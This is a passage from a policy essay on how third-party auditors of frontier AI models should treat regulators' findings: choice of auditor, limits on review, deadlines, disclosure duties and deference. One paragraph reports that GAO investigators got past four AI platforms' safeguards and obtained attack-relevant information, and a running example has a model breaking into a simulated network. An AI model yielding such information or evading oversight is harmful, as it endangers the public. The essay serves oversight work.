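| State assigns the firm | Weak | Strong, because the state hands out the work | Firms may avoid contradicting official findings |
| Random choice among licensed firms | Weak | Moderate, through the licence | Better work wins no extra business |
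| Pooled fund | Weak | Depends on who runs the fund | Someone has to divide the money |
| Compulsory insurance | Weaker, if the insurer chooses the auditor | Weak | Insurers cannot yet price the risk |

State assignment would therefore replace one dependency with the other. Random choice seems to suit disputes over official findings best, since neither side picks the firm. Scholl objects that random choice would remove the competition that supporters expect to improve testing. This objection is weaker when the firm's job is to check one finding rather than invent a better test.

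### Limits on what the auditor may reopen

The rules of an audit can limit the auditor's influence over an official finding, whoever picks the auditor. A limit on subject matter lets the auditor dispute the facts but not how much risk is acceptable. This prevents a private firm, perhaps one the developer chose, from relaxing a standard that a public body has set. Suppose a regulator adopted the limit of one in ten million a year from Buhl and colleagues' sketch and estimated a model's risk at one in twenty million. An auditor that estimated one in five million would have to report that the model exceeds the limit, and could not call that risk acceptable.

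The drawback of this limit is that a regulator can shield a doubtful factual claim from review by calling it policy. Auditors should therefore be free to reopen any statement that evidence could show to be wrong, whatever the regulator calls it. The limit also works only if someone with authority has set the standard. California's recommendations would have the state set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Without such a standard, a testing institute's remark that the remaining risk is low does not bind anyone. Apart from these problems, auditors can apply this limit now, and it is the easiest of the limits to defend.

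A limit on the record would confine the auditor to the evidence the regulator had. It would stop a developer from holding back favourable tests until a friendly auditor arrived, and it would spare the regulator from defending itself against evidence it never saw. For AI, these benefits do not justify the limit, because it would prevent the auditor in the running example from testing the new version.

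With an open record, though, a developer's auditor could repeat a test until it liked the result. The auditor should therefore write down its test plan before the first run and report every run. It should also send new evidence to the regulator, which may then correct its finding.

### Limits on time and remedy

A deadline stops an audit from holding up a release indefinitely or keeping an official warning in doubt for months, but it also makes mistakes more likely. METR's team had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, which would have been too short to catch one of their errors. They had taken a word in the agents' messages for a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

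Time pressure does less harm to findings of danger than to findings of safety. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Its investigators got past the safeguards of four AI platforms and, in less than 12 hours, obtained information from each that could be used in an attack. If they had failed for 12 hours, they would have learned little about whether a more patient attacker could succeed. Auditors of AI developers can work to a deadline as long as they list what they did not check and the safety case treats those points as unproven.

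Auditors should not be able to overrule a regulator's findings while developers choose their auditors. This would settle disputes quickly, but it would give a firm hired by the developer the last word on the developer's own model.

Sending a finding back leaves the decision with a public body, which may know something the auditor does not. This works only if the body has a duty to answer. An institute could accept that duty before the audit starts. Fourteen days to answer would be reasonable, since the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Secretary that long to answer a request to lift an order.

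An auditor needs no new legal power to publish a dissent if its contract allows it. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 813 includes a June 2026 proposal from Anthropic that evaluators publish reviews of developers' risk reports and state whether they disagree with the key claims. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns. The proposal covers developers' claims, but a contract could also cover the official findings a developer quotes. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to rely on evaluators with full editorial control, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

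Dissent leaves readers with two conflicting statements and no easy way to choose between them. A published reply from the regulator would help, and GAO's report offers a model. The four developers sent GAO written responses. GAO agreed with Anthropic that its tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. When OpenAI asked where the details in the attack plans had come from, GAO pointed to its account of its methods and repeated that ChatGPT had supplied usable information. Readers could see which objections GAO accepted and that it kept its main conclusion.

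For now, an AI auditor should publish its dissent and ask for a reply. If the details could help attackers, it can publish the conclusion and send the logs only to officials.

### When the auditor finds more danger than the regulator

Suppose the auditor in the running example lets the new version run for six hours and it breaks into the simulated network. The auditor should tell the developer the same day, because the developer can restrict the model at once. The auditor should inform the board or a safety committee as well as the team that wants to release the model. The auditor should also tell the institute, because other people may still be relying on the finding that the model "cannot break in".

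Any regulator with power over the developer should hear directly from the auditor. The redacted copy that Illinois requires within 30 days would come too late. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines are a better model, with 72 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk and seven days for an earlier finding that no longer holds. California's report proposes cutting developers' deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, but those incidents have already happened, while a surprising test result takes an auditor a little time to check. Seven days is enough, and the auditor can label the result unconfirmed if checks are still running.

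The audit contract has to permit these reports in advance. Otherwise the auditor would need its client's permission to contact the regulator, and the client could delay. California's report would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which might cover an audit firm's staff, depending on how the legislature drafts the law.

The auditor's report would not by itself stop the release, but the safety case could no longer rely on the institute's conclusion. The regulator might not be able to act at once either. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of a model, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that works. A break-in on a simulated network would probably not meet that standard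 of evidence. Early notice would still give officials time to run their own tests before the release.

### When the auditor finds less danger

The institute might report that the model can break in, and the auditor might then find that the successful run used a password someone had left in the test files. If the regulator has already issued an order based on the finding, the order binds the developer until the regulator or a court lifts it. If the finding has no legal force, the auditor should report the error and send the log to the institute. The developer should keep the safeguards it adopted because of the finding until the institute has had time to reply.

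Waiting can cost more than it saves. Suppose a month's delay costs $100 million and the feared accident would cost $10 billion. Delay is then worth it only if release would carry more than a 1 per cent chance of the accident during that month. An auditor might think that the warning has a 5 per cent chance of being right, and that a model with the ability it describes would have a 10 per cent chance of causing the accident in a given month. The risk is then 0.5 per cent, which is too low to justify the delay.

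Weighing deaths or damage to other people against a developer's revenue is a judgement about acceptable risk, which the auditor is not allowed to make. The auditor can put its estimate in the report and leave the choice to whoever is legally responsible for the release. If the institute does not reply by the deadline, the safety case should present the finding as disputed and include both views.

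### The one-way rule

A stricter approach would let auditors add concerns to the official record but never remove any. In the running example, the auditor could still narrow "cannot break in" to "did not break in within an hour", because that adds a concern. But it could not remove the finding in the password example, even if it had the log.

The rule's main advantage is that developers would have no reason to shop for a lenient auditor, since no auditor could cancel an official warning. It is also simple enough for a board or an insurer to apply without understanding the tests. The EU AI Act's scientific panel, which has 60 appointees according to TNW, works similarly. Its alerts can lead the Commission to investigate a model, but the Act does not let the panel cancel a concern that the Commission has raised.

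The objection to a one-way rule is that it makes a regulator's mistakes hard to correct. Only the regulator could withdraw a false warning, and it may not want to admit an error. Auditors would also have little reason to examine warnings closely, since finding a mistake would change nothing.

False alarms would also accumulate under a rule that never removes them. If each review wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models, as in the earlier invented example, and the reviews are independent, the chance that a harmless model has at least one false alarm after ten reviews is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The FRONTIER Act's assessment reports, due at least every six months, would reach ten within five years. Real reviews would share some methods, so the figure would be lower, but many harmless models would still have a false alarm on record.

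A softer version keeps most of the benefit. The auditor could not on its own remove an official concern, but could contest one with specific evidence, and the regulator would have to answer by a deadline. If the regulator missed the deadline, or its answer ignored the evidence, a second auditor chosen at random would decide whether the safety case could set the concern aside.

When a model changes significantly, a finding of safety should lapse, but a finding of danger should stand until someone tests the new version. Otherwise a developer could clear a warning with a routine update.

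### When the regulator has lost expertise or independence

Any rule of deference is hardest to apply when the regulator has lost the skill or independence that justified deferring to it. The American testing institute, CAISSI, may be such a case. The government has renamed it twice, and it has stopped publishing its research. In its client advisory *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staffing have affected the institute's capacity and independence. The prospect of such questions does not show that the institute's findings have got worse.

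A weakened regulator's orders still bind the developer, but an auditor should give the regulator's findings less weight as evidence. A developer will call a regulator incompetent whenever it dislikes a finding, and the auditor has a reason to agree because the developer pays it. The auditor should therefore look for problems with the particular finding. Besides the five Harvard questions, it can ask whether the people who designed the test still worked at the regulator when the test ran, and whether anyone can still produce the logs. A finding from before the staff left should keep its weight for the model version it covered.

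The one-way rule works well if politicians press the regulator to play down a danger, because auditors can add the missing concerns. But it also prevents auditors from correcting a warning that politicians have exaggerated to hurt a company they dislike. The softer version handles both cases better, provided that neither the regulator nor the developer can influence the choice of the second auditor.

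A government could also threaten a dissenting auditor's licence. Legislatures could reduce this risk by prohibiting revocation for a reasoned dissent and by letting auditors appeal to a court. A firm licensed by several governments also has less to fear from any one of them.

The auditor can also be wrong when the regulator is weak. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. If the auditor's own test is no better than the regulator's, the auditor should mark the point as unverifiable. The developer then has to support the release in some other way, for example by limiting who can use the model.
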